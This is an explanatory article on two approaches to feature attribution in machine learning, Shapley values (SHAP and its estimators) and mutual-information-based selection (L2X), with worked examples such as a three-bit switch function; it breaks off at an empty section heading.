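# Shapley Values and Mutual Information as Two Notions of Feature Relevance in Explaining Models

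## What do "feature", "removal" and "information" mean here?

Feature attribution is the part of explainable machine learning concerned with how much each input to a model mattered to a prediction. A bank's model turns income, age and debts into a probability of default, and the applicant or the bank's auditor wants to know which inputs drove the result. Two families of methods define "mattered" in different ways. Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, come from game theory and give every input a score for its share in the output. Learning-to-explain methods such as L2X come from information theory and select a small group of inputs that together reveal as much as possible about the output. The two can disagree about the same prediction of the same model, and understanding the disagreement requires a few terms from probability.

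### Models, features and subsets

A feature is one input variable, or a group of variables treated as a unit, such as a word in a review or a patch of an image. A classifier takes features x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns a probability for each possible label, so we can write it as a conditional distribution p(y|x), the probability of label y when the input is x. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), which introduced L2X, uses this setup. Capital letters (X, Y) stand for quantities that vary from case to case, and small letters stand for their values in one case.

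Y here is the label according to the model, which may differ from the true label. The definitions in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) apply both to the population that produced the data and to a trained model. A completely accurate explanation of a badly trained diagnostic model can still be wrong about medicine.

S is a subset of the features, and x_S is their values in the given input. If S = {1, 3}, then x_S consists of x1 and x3, and the other features are hidden.

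A local explanation concerns one prediction (why did this patient get this diagnosis?), while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset (which variables does it rely on across all patients?). A feature can be decisive for one patient but nearly irrelevant on average if few patients have the unusual value that makes it decisive. SHAP and L2X both produce local explanations, though L2X first learns one rule from many inputs and then applies it to each input separately.

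### Hiding features from a model

Both families require the model's output "given only x_S", but a model normally has no such output, because it is a function of all d inputs and none can be left blank. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 explanation methods and finds that each has a convention for getting around this. The paper requires that the result of a proper convention depend only on the features kept, and that it equal the model's ordinary output when all of them are kept. Blurring a mountain in an image fails the first requirement because the mountain is still recognisable, so the result can still depend on the pixels that were supposedly removed.

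Such a convention is called a removal rule. It lets us define a value function v(S), which assigns a number to every subset S of the features. The simplest choice for v(S) is the model's output when we know only the features in S.

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, whether a person is heavy and whether the person has a high body mass index (BMI). It outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Half the population is heavy, half has a high BMI, and nine in ten heavy people have a high BMI. When both inputs are known, the output for a heavy person with a high BMI is 1. What is the output if we know only that the person is heavy?

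The fixed-value rule replaces each hidden feature with a chosen reference value r, so v(S) = f(x_S, r). If the reference is "no high BMI", the answer is 0. This rule is exact and takes little computation, but the reference can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for computing Shapley values, describes a linear model of height, weight and gender with zero as the reference for every feature. A man's gender has no effect on his prediction if men are coded as 0, but lowers it by 10 if men are coded as 1, even though the man is the same and the two models are equivalent.

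The marginal rule replaces the hidden features with draws from the data, regardless of the kept values, and averages the model's outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_hidden)]. When "heavy" is kept and BMI is hidden, the result is 0.5 because half the population has a high BMI. Half of these draws pair "heavy" with "no high BMI", although only one heavy person in ten lacks a high BMI. When several features are hidden, the usual version draws them together from one row of the data, which preserves the dependence among them and removes only their dependence on the kept features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists drawing each hidden feature independently as a separate variant.

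The conditional rule also averages over draws, but only over cases that match the kept features' values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Among heavy people, nine in ten have a high BMI, so the rule gives 0.9. In practice, there may be too few matching cases to average over. In an example from the same 2022 survey, the only person in the dataset with a height of 5.879 feet may be the one whose prediction is being explained. Implementations therefore have to model the conditional distribution or approximate it in some other way.

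So the same question about the same model has three answers: 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are mutually independent. There is an argument for preferring the conditional rule when discussing probabilities. Covert and colleagues proved that, for a given distribution of inputs, it is the only rule under which the outputs for all subsets together obey the laws of probability. The fixed-value rule meets this condition only under a hypothetical distribution in which every input always equals the reference. Reading p(y|x_S) as an ordinary conditional probability therefore commits one to the conditional rule.

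Practice is still unsettled, and two papers from February 2026 disagree about which removal rule is standard. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal rule has become the preferred one in recent work, and the most widely used SHAP software applies it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard. If a SHAP score is reported without its removal rule, readers cannot tell which quantity it is. The choice of rule determines, among other things, whether a feature that the model never uses can get credit.

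### Information, in coin flips

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome Y, measured in bits: H(Y) = Σ p(y) log2(1/p(y)). A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y after learning X. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight, and a witness reports the result correctly three times in four. After the report, the result is as uncertain as that of the biased coin above, so the report carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. This is less than a fifth of what a perfect witness would supply, because a guesser with no information would already be right half the time.

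Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the information X adds about Y once Z is known. Let Y be the pair of results from two fair coin tosses, Z the first toss and X the second. Knowing Z leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y and knowing both tosses leaves none, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The information X and Z together give about Y equals what Z gives alone plus what X adds to it, here 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

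The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log2(p(y)/q(y)), measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is zero when the two are equal. If p is the biased coin and q the fair one, the divergence is 0.75 × log2(1.5) + 0.25 × log2(0.5) = 0.189 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.208 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric, unlike an ordinary distance. The 0.189 bits matches the witness's figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one believes about Y after seeing X and what one believed before.

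The log loss of a forecast is log2(1/q(y)), where q(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome y. A forecaster who gives heads 75% loses 0.415 bits if the coin lands heads and 2 bits if it lands tails. If the coin is fair, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.415 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.208 bits, which equals the coin's entropy (1 bit) plus the KL divergence between the truth and the forecast (0.208 bits). The average loss is never lower than the entropy, and equals it only when the forecast gives the true probabilities. Features that allow a lower average log loss therefore carry more information, and L2X uses this to turn a statement about information into an objective for training a network.

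### Redundancy and synergy

Mutual information does not always add up across features. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses very small examples to illustrate the two ways this additivity can fail.

Let X1 and X2 both be exact copies of a fair bit Y. Each carries 1 bit of information about Y, and the pair also carries 1 bit. Features like these, which carry the same information about the output, are called redundant. Given X2, X1 adds no information about Y, so I(X1;Y|X2) = 0.

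Now let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only X1 or only X2 leaves even odds on Y, so each feature alone carries 0 bits of information about Y, but the two together carry 1 bit. Information that features carry only jointly is called synergy. In this example, I(X1;Y|X2) is 1 bit, although I(X1;Y) is 0.

Two features can carry the same amount of information without being redundant. In the example of two tosses above, each toss carries 1 bit about the pair, but the bits are different, so the two tosses together carry 2 bits.

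Subtracting the information that the features carry one by one from the information they carry together measures the balance between synergy and redundancy, but it can hide both when they occur in the same system. The result is −1 for the copies and +1 for exclusive-or, as expected. Griffith and Koch combine these two cases in one system, where Y has two parts, one that either feature reveals and one that only the pair reveals. Together the features carry 2 bits and separately 1 each, so the subtraction gives 0, although the system contains one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, traced the negative values of an older measure of this type to a confusion of redundancy with synergy. The pure cases are not in dispute, but when Griffith and Koch wrote, researchers had not agreed on the right measure for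 mixed ones.

### The switch function

Most real models mix these effects. For a simple example, let X1, X2 and X3 be independent fair bits, with Y = X2 if X1 = 0 and Y = X3 otherwise. X1 only determines which of the other two features Y equals.

Chen and colleagues used a function of this kind to test L2X. Their synthetic dataset has ten features, and the first determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control flow feature and give a medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the feature to use for predicting death. If the level is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

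The input to explain is x = (0, 1, 0). The switch selects X2, so Y = 1. The table gives the probability of that output for each subset of known features. The last column gives the mutual information between the same features and Y, which is an average over all eight possible inputs.

| Features known | P(Y = 1) given their values in x | Information about Y over all inputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
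| {1} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {2} | 0.75 | 0.189 |
| {3} | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

In the row for {2}, the switch selects X2, which is 1, half the time, and half the time it selects X3, which is 1 with probability 0.5. That gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Over all inputs, X2 agrees with Y three times in four, like the witness, so it carries the same 0.189 bits.

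X1 alone provides no information, but it adds 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits once X2 is known, so the switch is an example of synergy.

The row for {1, 3} shows how much a single input can differ from the average. On average over all inputs, these two features carry half a bit of information about Y, because they determine Y whenever X1 = 1. At this input X1 = 0, so X3 is irrelevant and the probability stays at 0.5.

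Only the rows for {1, 2} and for all three features give the full model's answer of 1. A sufficient subset is a set of features that gives the same output distribution as the full set, and the smallest one here is {1, 2}.

Because the bits are independent, the marginal and conditional rules both produce the middle column. The fixed-value rule produces a different column. If it set every hidden bit to 0, the entry for {2} would be f(0, 1, 0) = 1, and the entry for {1, 3} would be f(0, 0, 0) = 0.

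Shapley values and methods like L2X address different questions about this table. A Shapley value measures how much a given feature changed the output, averaged over the other features one might already have known. L2X and related methods identify a few features that would let one predict the output.

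## What does a Shapley value measure?

### Dividing a payoff

The Shapley value, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every group S of players, where the empty group's payoff is zero. The Shapley value is one way to divide the total payoff among the players, given what every group would earn.

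In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose a bakery employs a baker and a shop assistant. The baker alone earns 100 a day, the assistant alone earns nothing, and together they earn 240. If the baker arrives first, she adds 100 and the assistant adds 140. If the assistant arrives first, he adds nothing and the baker adds 240. Paying people what they add on arrival would make their pay depend on who arrived first. Shapley's solution averages what each person adds over the possible orders of arrival, which gives the baker 170 and the assistant 70.

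To explain a model, we treat its features as the players and the value function v(S) as the payoff for a set S of features. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change in v when i is added, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φ_i is the average marginal contribution of i to the features that precede it, over all d! orderings of the d features.

Many orders lead to the same comparison. If features 2 and 5 are in place when feature 1 arrives, it makes no difference which of them came first, or in what order the rest follow. Grouping such orders together gives the usual formula, a sum over all subsets S that do not contain i:

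φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are |S|! ways to order the features in S before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order the rest after it, so the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. Each subset size gets the same total weight, 1/d, split equally among the subsets of that size. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 0.1, while the 126 sets of four other features share a weight of 0.1. A feature's contribution on its own, or when added last, therefore counts for far more than its contribution to any particular mid-sized set.

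### The switch function, order by order

In the switch function, Y equals X2 if X1 = 0 and X3 otherwise. The input is x = (0, 1, 0), the output is Y = 1, and v(S) is the probability of that output given the features in S. With no features known, v is 0.5. Each row below shows one order in which the features become known.

| Order of arrival | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
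| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

In the fourth row, learning that X2 = 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Then learning that X3 = 0 brings it back to 0.5, because the switch might still select X3. Finally, learning that X1 = 0 raises it to 1.

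X2 raises the probability by 0.5 if it comes after the switch and by 0.25 if it comes before. X3 lowers the probability by 0.25 if it comes before the switch and has no effect if it comes after. The switch has no effect when it comes first, but its Shapley value is still 0.25 because it makes the other two features easier to interpret.

The subset formula gives the same result with fewer terms. For three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The score of X1 is then 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

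### The four axioms

The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem. For a given v, the Shapley value is the only way to assign scores that satisfies four conditions.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the gap between the model's output for this input and the output we would expect knowing nothing about the input. In the example, 0.25 + 0.375 − 0.125 = 1 − 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this condition as part of framing the problem, since the aim is to divide the entire difference among the features.

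Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them. A feature that adds nothing to any subset, called a null player, must get a score of zero. Both conditions apply to v, not to the model's formula. This difference matters when a feature the model never uses is correlated with one it does use.

Additivity requires that when v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score under v is the sum of its scores under the two. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so under the marginal rule we can compute the scores for each tree separately and average them.

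Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a requirement of fairness. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that adding two games together has no especially clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Without it, though, the other three axioms would also allow us to give zero to the null players and split the total equally among everyone else. In the switch function, each feature would then get 0.167, including X3, which never raised the probability. If we dropped symmetry instead, we could always use one order of arrival, and the order 1, 2, 3 would give all the credit to X2.

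### A unique value for each v

The theorem takes the value function as given and provides no basis for choosing one. Suppose we explain the same prediction with the fixed-value rule, which replaces hidden features with reference values. If the reference is (0, 0, 0), only revealing X2 changes the output, from 0 to 1, so the Shapley values are 0, 1 and 0. If the reference is (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 at both the reference and the input, so the Shapley values must add up to zero. They are 0.5 for the switch, 0 for X2 and −0.5 for X3.

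X2 therefore gets all the credit or none of it for the same prediction of the same model, depending on which input we compare against, and both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. When we compare against an input of all zeros, all that matters is that X2 is 1. When we compare against an input of all ones, X2 is the same in both inputs, and the change in X3 would have lowered the output to 0 if the switch had not changed too.

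This is Sundararajan and Najmi's main complaint. They list several ways of turning a model into a game and conclude that the variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for preferring any one of them. That is a little strong, since the theorem does rule out other ways of scoring once v is chosen. But the axioms don't determine whether to compare a loan applicant with the average applicant, a successful one or a blank form. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they ask researchers to report the value function along with the scores.

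The units of v are also a choice. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and then from 0.75 to 0.9 takes steps of 0.25 and 0.15. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the two steps are equal because each one triples the odds.

### From games to SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Others had already applied Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee contributed the idea of treating the explanation as a small model that starts from a base value and adds a number for each feature present. They showed that six existing methods have this form.

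For a prediction f(x), they define v(S) by the conditional rule, as E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. With no features this is the model's average output, and with all of them it is the prediction itself. Efficiency then becomes:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ_1 + φ_2 + ... + φ_d

A SHAP explanation thus divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is easy to check in a linear model with independent features. For example, a credit model might add 2 points of risk for each missed payment. If the average applicant has missed one payment and an applicant has missed four, the SHAP value for that applicant's missed payments is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 points.

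Conditional expectations are difficult to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee then assume that the features are independent, which in practice replaces the conditional rule with the marginal one. SHAP has referred to both quantities ever since.

Lundberg and Lee also gave their own version of the uniqueness theorem, with three conditions. The first is efficiency under another name, and the second gives zero to features missing from the input. The third, consistency, says that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before, its score must not fall. They argued that these conditions made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Scoring features by their contributions in one fixed order meets all three conditions but treats identical features differently. For a product of three yes-or-no features that are all 1 in the input and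 rarely 1 in the population, this method gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last. Restoring symmetry as a condition fixes the theorem and does not change the SHAP scores.

### Estimating the average

A set of d features has 2^d subsets, so three features have 8, twenty have about a million and thirty have about a billion. Under the marginal rule, each v(S) is an average over rows of data. With a sample of 100 rows and twenty features, calculating exact Shapley values for one prediction takes about 100 million runs of the model.

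The simplest solution is to sample some orders at random. For each order, we add the features one at a time and record how much v changes, then average each feature's changes across the orders. Each order yields one contribution for every feature, and the estimates always add up to the correct total. We can also sample separately for each feature, which takes more evaluations but lets us use more of them on the features whose contributions vary most. In Chen and colleagues' tests, these adaptive methods converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, though not on datasets with 10 and 79. Their survey explains that large datasets contain many features with almost no effect, which a few samples are enough to establish. When the researchers added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the adaptive methods were affected least.

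Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, takes a different route. It looks for the additive function g(S) = v(no features) + (sum of φ_i for i in S) that comes closest to v over all subsets. The function must agree with v exactly for the empty set and the full set. For the other subsets we minimise the squared error, weighting each subset by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

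where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, the best-fitting φ_i are exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit the theorem to Charnes and others in 1988. LIME, an earlier explanation method, also fits a linear model to the outputs for partly hidden inputs, but it chooses its weights by rule of thumb and so does not in general recover the Shapley values.

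We can check this on the switch function, where the weights for all single features and pairs are equal. The table compares v with the additive function built from 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125.

| Features known | v(S) | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| {2} | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| {3} | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1.125 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.75 |

No other three numbers that sum to 0.5 give a smaller squared error, but the fit is mediocre. It overshoots everywhere and produces a "probability" of 1.125. An additive function cannot express that the switch is useless on its own but decisive in combination with other features. With more features, the weights become very uneven. Among ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

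Kernel SHAP saves time by solving the regression on a random sample of subsets. Practitioners have long known that the estimates improve if every sampled subset is paired with its complement, the set of features left out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v for a subset and v for its complement, so anything the two values share only adds noise to the estimates, and pairing removes it. They built an estimator, OddSHAP, on this fact and compared it with ten others on eight problems with 14 to 101 features, allowing about 100 evaluations of v per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank and the lowest error on the four largest problems, but another method did better on each of the four smallest, which had 14 to 30 features. On a health survey dataset with 79 features, its mean squared error was about a sixtieth that of sampling feature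 orders.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a neural network to output the scores directly. The regression lets them do this without first computing a large collection of correct Shapley values for the network to learn from. In each training step, the network outputs scores for a random input and class, and the training procedure draws a random subset and penalises the squared difference between v for that subset and the value the scores imply for it. A network that minimised this penalty perfectly, with its scores constrained to add up to the right total, would output exact Shapley values, but in practice the network only approximates them. The method divides any gap between the sum of the network's scores and the required total equally among the features.

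Once trained, FastSHAP's explainer network explains a prediction in one pass. On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. By default, FastSHAP obtains v from a second network trained to predict the original model's output from partly masked inputs, which approximates the conditional rule. Errors in this second network carry over into the scores, no matter how well the explainer is trained.

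### Where exact calculation is feasible

All these estimators approximate the same quantity, which can be computed exactly for some models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that exact computation is generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. Linear models have such a structure, as the example of missed payments showed. So do decision trees, since each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. TreeSHAP uses this property to compute exact scores under the marginal rule in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of reference rows.

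The removal rule can determine whether Shapley values can be computed efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules across several types of model. For decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of trees that predict a number, the fixed-value and marginal rules allow exact computation in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows moderately with the size of the problem, even for a broad class of distributions with dependent features. Under the conditional rule, exact computation for the same models is efficient if the features are independent, but NP-hard if the distribution is that of a dataset. NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

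Exact Shapley values can also be hard to compute for models that look simple. A generalised additive model, which many people consider interpretable by design, computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), these values are easy to compute when the model outputs the sum itself and each feature has a small, fixed number of possible values. If the model instead outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold, the problem becomes #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. The Shapley values then depend on how many combinations of hidden features would push the sum past the threshold, which can't be worked out from each term separately. Marzouk and colleagues found a similar divide between tree ensembles that predict a number and those that vote on a class.

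Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks in general, even under the fixed-value rule. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that, for networks with binary weights and activations, limiting both the width of the layers and the number of connections makes the computation easier, while limiting the number of layers does not.

These results describe the worst case, and scores can be easier to compute for particular networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) adapts techniques for proving properties of neural networks. Its algorithm groups subsets, calculates the most and the least that a feature could add to any subset in a group, and splits any group whose limits are too far apart. It returns guaranteed limits on each score, which narrow until they meet. On tabular data, the standard program that enumerates all subsets was faster up to about a million subsets and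 then ran out of memory, while the new algorithm produced exact scores for up to 33 million. It also handled a digit-recognition network with 64 image patches, which have more than 10^19 subsets, in 34 seconds, because v was constant over large groups of them. However, it could not find tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

### Does the average mean anything?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is often the wrong quantity to compute, in which case better algorithms do not help. Each marginal contribution measures the difference feature i makes to someone who already knows the features in S. The Shapley value averages these differences over all such sets, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that this is a sensible way to summarise them. Drawing on research into how people explain things, they note that people choose the contrast that matters to them and ignore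 the rest.

The switch function partly supports them. X2 adds 0.25 or 0.5 depending on whether we know the switch. Its score, 0.375, is the average of the two and doesn't match what X2 adds in either case. A doctor who already has the result of the deciding test wants to know what the next test would add, but the average includes orders in which the deciding test comes last.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. When asked why the wings are long, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over the mutations, either of which is enough at that temperature. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the outcome additively among the three is fundamentally at odds with this preference. But with a baseline beetle that has neither mutation and is at the wrong temperature, the temperature's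 Shapley value is 2/3 and each mutation's is 1/6, which matches the ranking people prefer. The scores don't indicate, however, that the temperature was necessary, which is why people prefer to cite it.

Another of their examples, a more damaging one, is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero if any feature is hidden, so only the full set of features can have a nonzero value. Every feature therefore gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, whether the feature itself is 100 or 0.01. These scores don't show which change to the input would move the output most.

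The usual reply is that the Shapley value is meant to divide a total, not to answer that question. Recent papers still introduce it this way. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes it as a way to "fairly" distribute the payoff among the players. On this view, we average over orders because there is no reason to put one feature before another. An equal split of the product is also fair, because no factor contributes anything without the others. Another defence, based on the regression behind Kernel SHAP, is that the scores are the best additive summary of v and that we can measure how much that summary misses.

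I find no contradiction between the objection and the reply.

Shapley values are a good way to divide a difference in a model's output fairly among its features, but they leave open whether that difference is the one worth explaining. In the switch function, the scores account for the step from the average output of 0.5 to 1, although the model never outputs 0.5. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about averages in general, noting that someone who understands the situation may have no reason to expect the "expected" output.

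A feature's share of the total also doesn't show whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. In another of their examples, a model has a single input and computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. The large positive score might encourage this person to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change would lower it. The mistake comes from treating a comparison with the average output as advice on how to change x, and not from averaging over orders of arrival, since a single feature has only one order.

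*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features irrelevant by a logical definition can score higher than relevant ones. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

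## What does a selector trained on mutual information measure?

A Shapley explanation of a 400-word film review assigns a number to each word, while L2X selects ten of the words. Chen and colleagues, who introduced L2X, trained it to select the words in each review that best predict a sentiment classifier's output. They also used it to select one sentence per review and four of the 49 patches in each image of a handwritten digit.

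The selector is a function that takes an input x and returns a subset S of k features, where the user sets k. It can pick different features for each input, which is why this is called instancewise selection.

### From an average to a single prediction

L2X looks for the selector that solves this problem:

maximise I(X_S; Y), where S is the selector's choice for X and |S| = k

Here Y is the model's output. Mutual information is an average over all inputs, which makes it an odd basis for explaining one of them. Chen and colleagues resolve this with a theorem. The best selector chooses, for each x, the subset that minimises

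Σ p(y|x) log2(1/p(y|x_S))

with the sum running over the possible labels y. This is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows only the k values in x_S and tries to predict what the model will output for x. Other inputs matter only through p(y|x_S), since the forecaster has to consider what the hidden features might be.

The mutual information equals H(Y) minus the average log loss, and H(Y) is the same for every selector, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the average loss. That average has one term for each input, and the features chosen for one input don't restrict those chosen for another. Minimising each term therefore minimises the average. Conversely, a selector that makes a worse choice on a set of inputs with positive probability has a higher average loss, so it is not optimal.

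Equivalently, the best k features are those whose values, if known to both a sender and a receiver, let the sender communicate the model's output in the fewest bits. An efficient code uses about log2(1/p) bits to send a label with probability p.

In the theorem, p(y|x_S) depends on the values of the selected features, not on the fact that the selector chose them. A trained predictor can learn to use that fact too, which makes it possible for the selector to encode information about y in its choice of features.

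### The switch function with two features

In the switch function, where X1 determines whether Y copies X2 or X3, any fixed pair of features carries 0.5 bits about Y. A selector that can choose a different pair for each input can pick {1, 2} when X1 = 0 and {1, 3} when X1 = 1. The predictor then always receives X1 and the feature that Y copies, so it predicts Y perfectly and the selected features carry the full 1 bit.

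The table applies the theorem to x = (0, 1, 0), where Y = 1. The model gives this output with certainty, so the expected log loss is log2(1/P(Y = 1)).

| Features shown | P(Y = 1) given their values | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {2} | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| {3} | 0.25 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 |

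With k = 2, the answer is {1, 2}, because the other two pairs leave a full bit of uncertainty.

Sometimes two pairs tie for best. At x = (0, 1, 1), X2 and X3 are both 1, so Y must be 1 whichever of them the switch selects. The pair {2, 3}, which leaves out the switch, is then as good as {1, 2}, and an optimal selector may return either.

### Training the selector and the predictor

We can write down p(y|x_S) for every subset in the switch function, but rarely for a real model. For example, there are 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49, each with its own conditional distribution. L2X therefore trains two neural networks together, a selector and a predictor q(y|x_S) that approximates the true distribution.

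An imperfect predictor can only make the selected features look less informative than they are. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the shortfall as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's. H(Y) minus the predictor's loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. L2X maximises this variational lower bound.

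For example, X2 agrees with Y three times in four and carries 0.189 bits about it. An overconfident predictor that always assigns agreement a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.75 × 0.152 + 0.25 × 3.322 = 0.944 bits. The bound is then 1 − 0.944 = 0.056 bits, less than a third of the true value.

Training can raise the bound by improving the predictor or by selecting better features. If the predictor handles certain combinations of features badly, the selector will learn to avoid them, even when they carry more information. A trained selector therefore measures the information that this particular predictor can extract.

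A single predictor network serves all the subsets, taking x as input with the hidden features replaced by zeros. Because it is trained on these inputs, it approximates the conditional rule, although filling in zeros resembles the fixed-value rule. Chen and colleagues assume continuous features, for which a value of exactly 0 has probability zero. For text, they represent each word as a vector and replace hidden words with a vector of zeros. In the switch function, a zero would be ambiguous, since it could mean a hidden feature or a bit that is 0. The general formulation in Jethani and colleagues avoids this by marking hidden features with a symbol outside their normal range.

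The harder problem is training the selector. Choosing a subset is an all-or-nothing step, and a small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, exactly as it was. Gradient descent then has nothing to follow. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i. If we add random noise G_i = −log(−log u_i) to each log p_i, with u_i uniform between 0 and 1, the feature with the highest total is a random draw from these probabilities. L2X replaces "the highest" with a smooth version:

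C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

The sum runs over all features j, and the temperature τ determines how close the result is to a definite choice. If two features have totals 0.5 apart, the one with the larger total gets 62% of the weight at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use.

To select k features, L2X makes k such draws independently and keeps each feature's largest value across them. It multiplies each feature by that value, which leaves some features nearly intact and brings the others close to zero. In each training step, it makes these draws for a batch of inputs and adjusts both networks to reduce the predictor's log loss against the model's output probabilities, so it needs no true labels.

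Independent draws can pick the same feature more than once. If the selector spreads its weight equally over ten words, ten draws will pick only about 6.5 different words on average. The predictor therefore learns mostly from sets smaller than the one the user sees. When explaining a prediction, L2X ranks the features by the selector's weights and returns the top k, without sampling.

### A price for each feature

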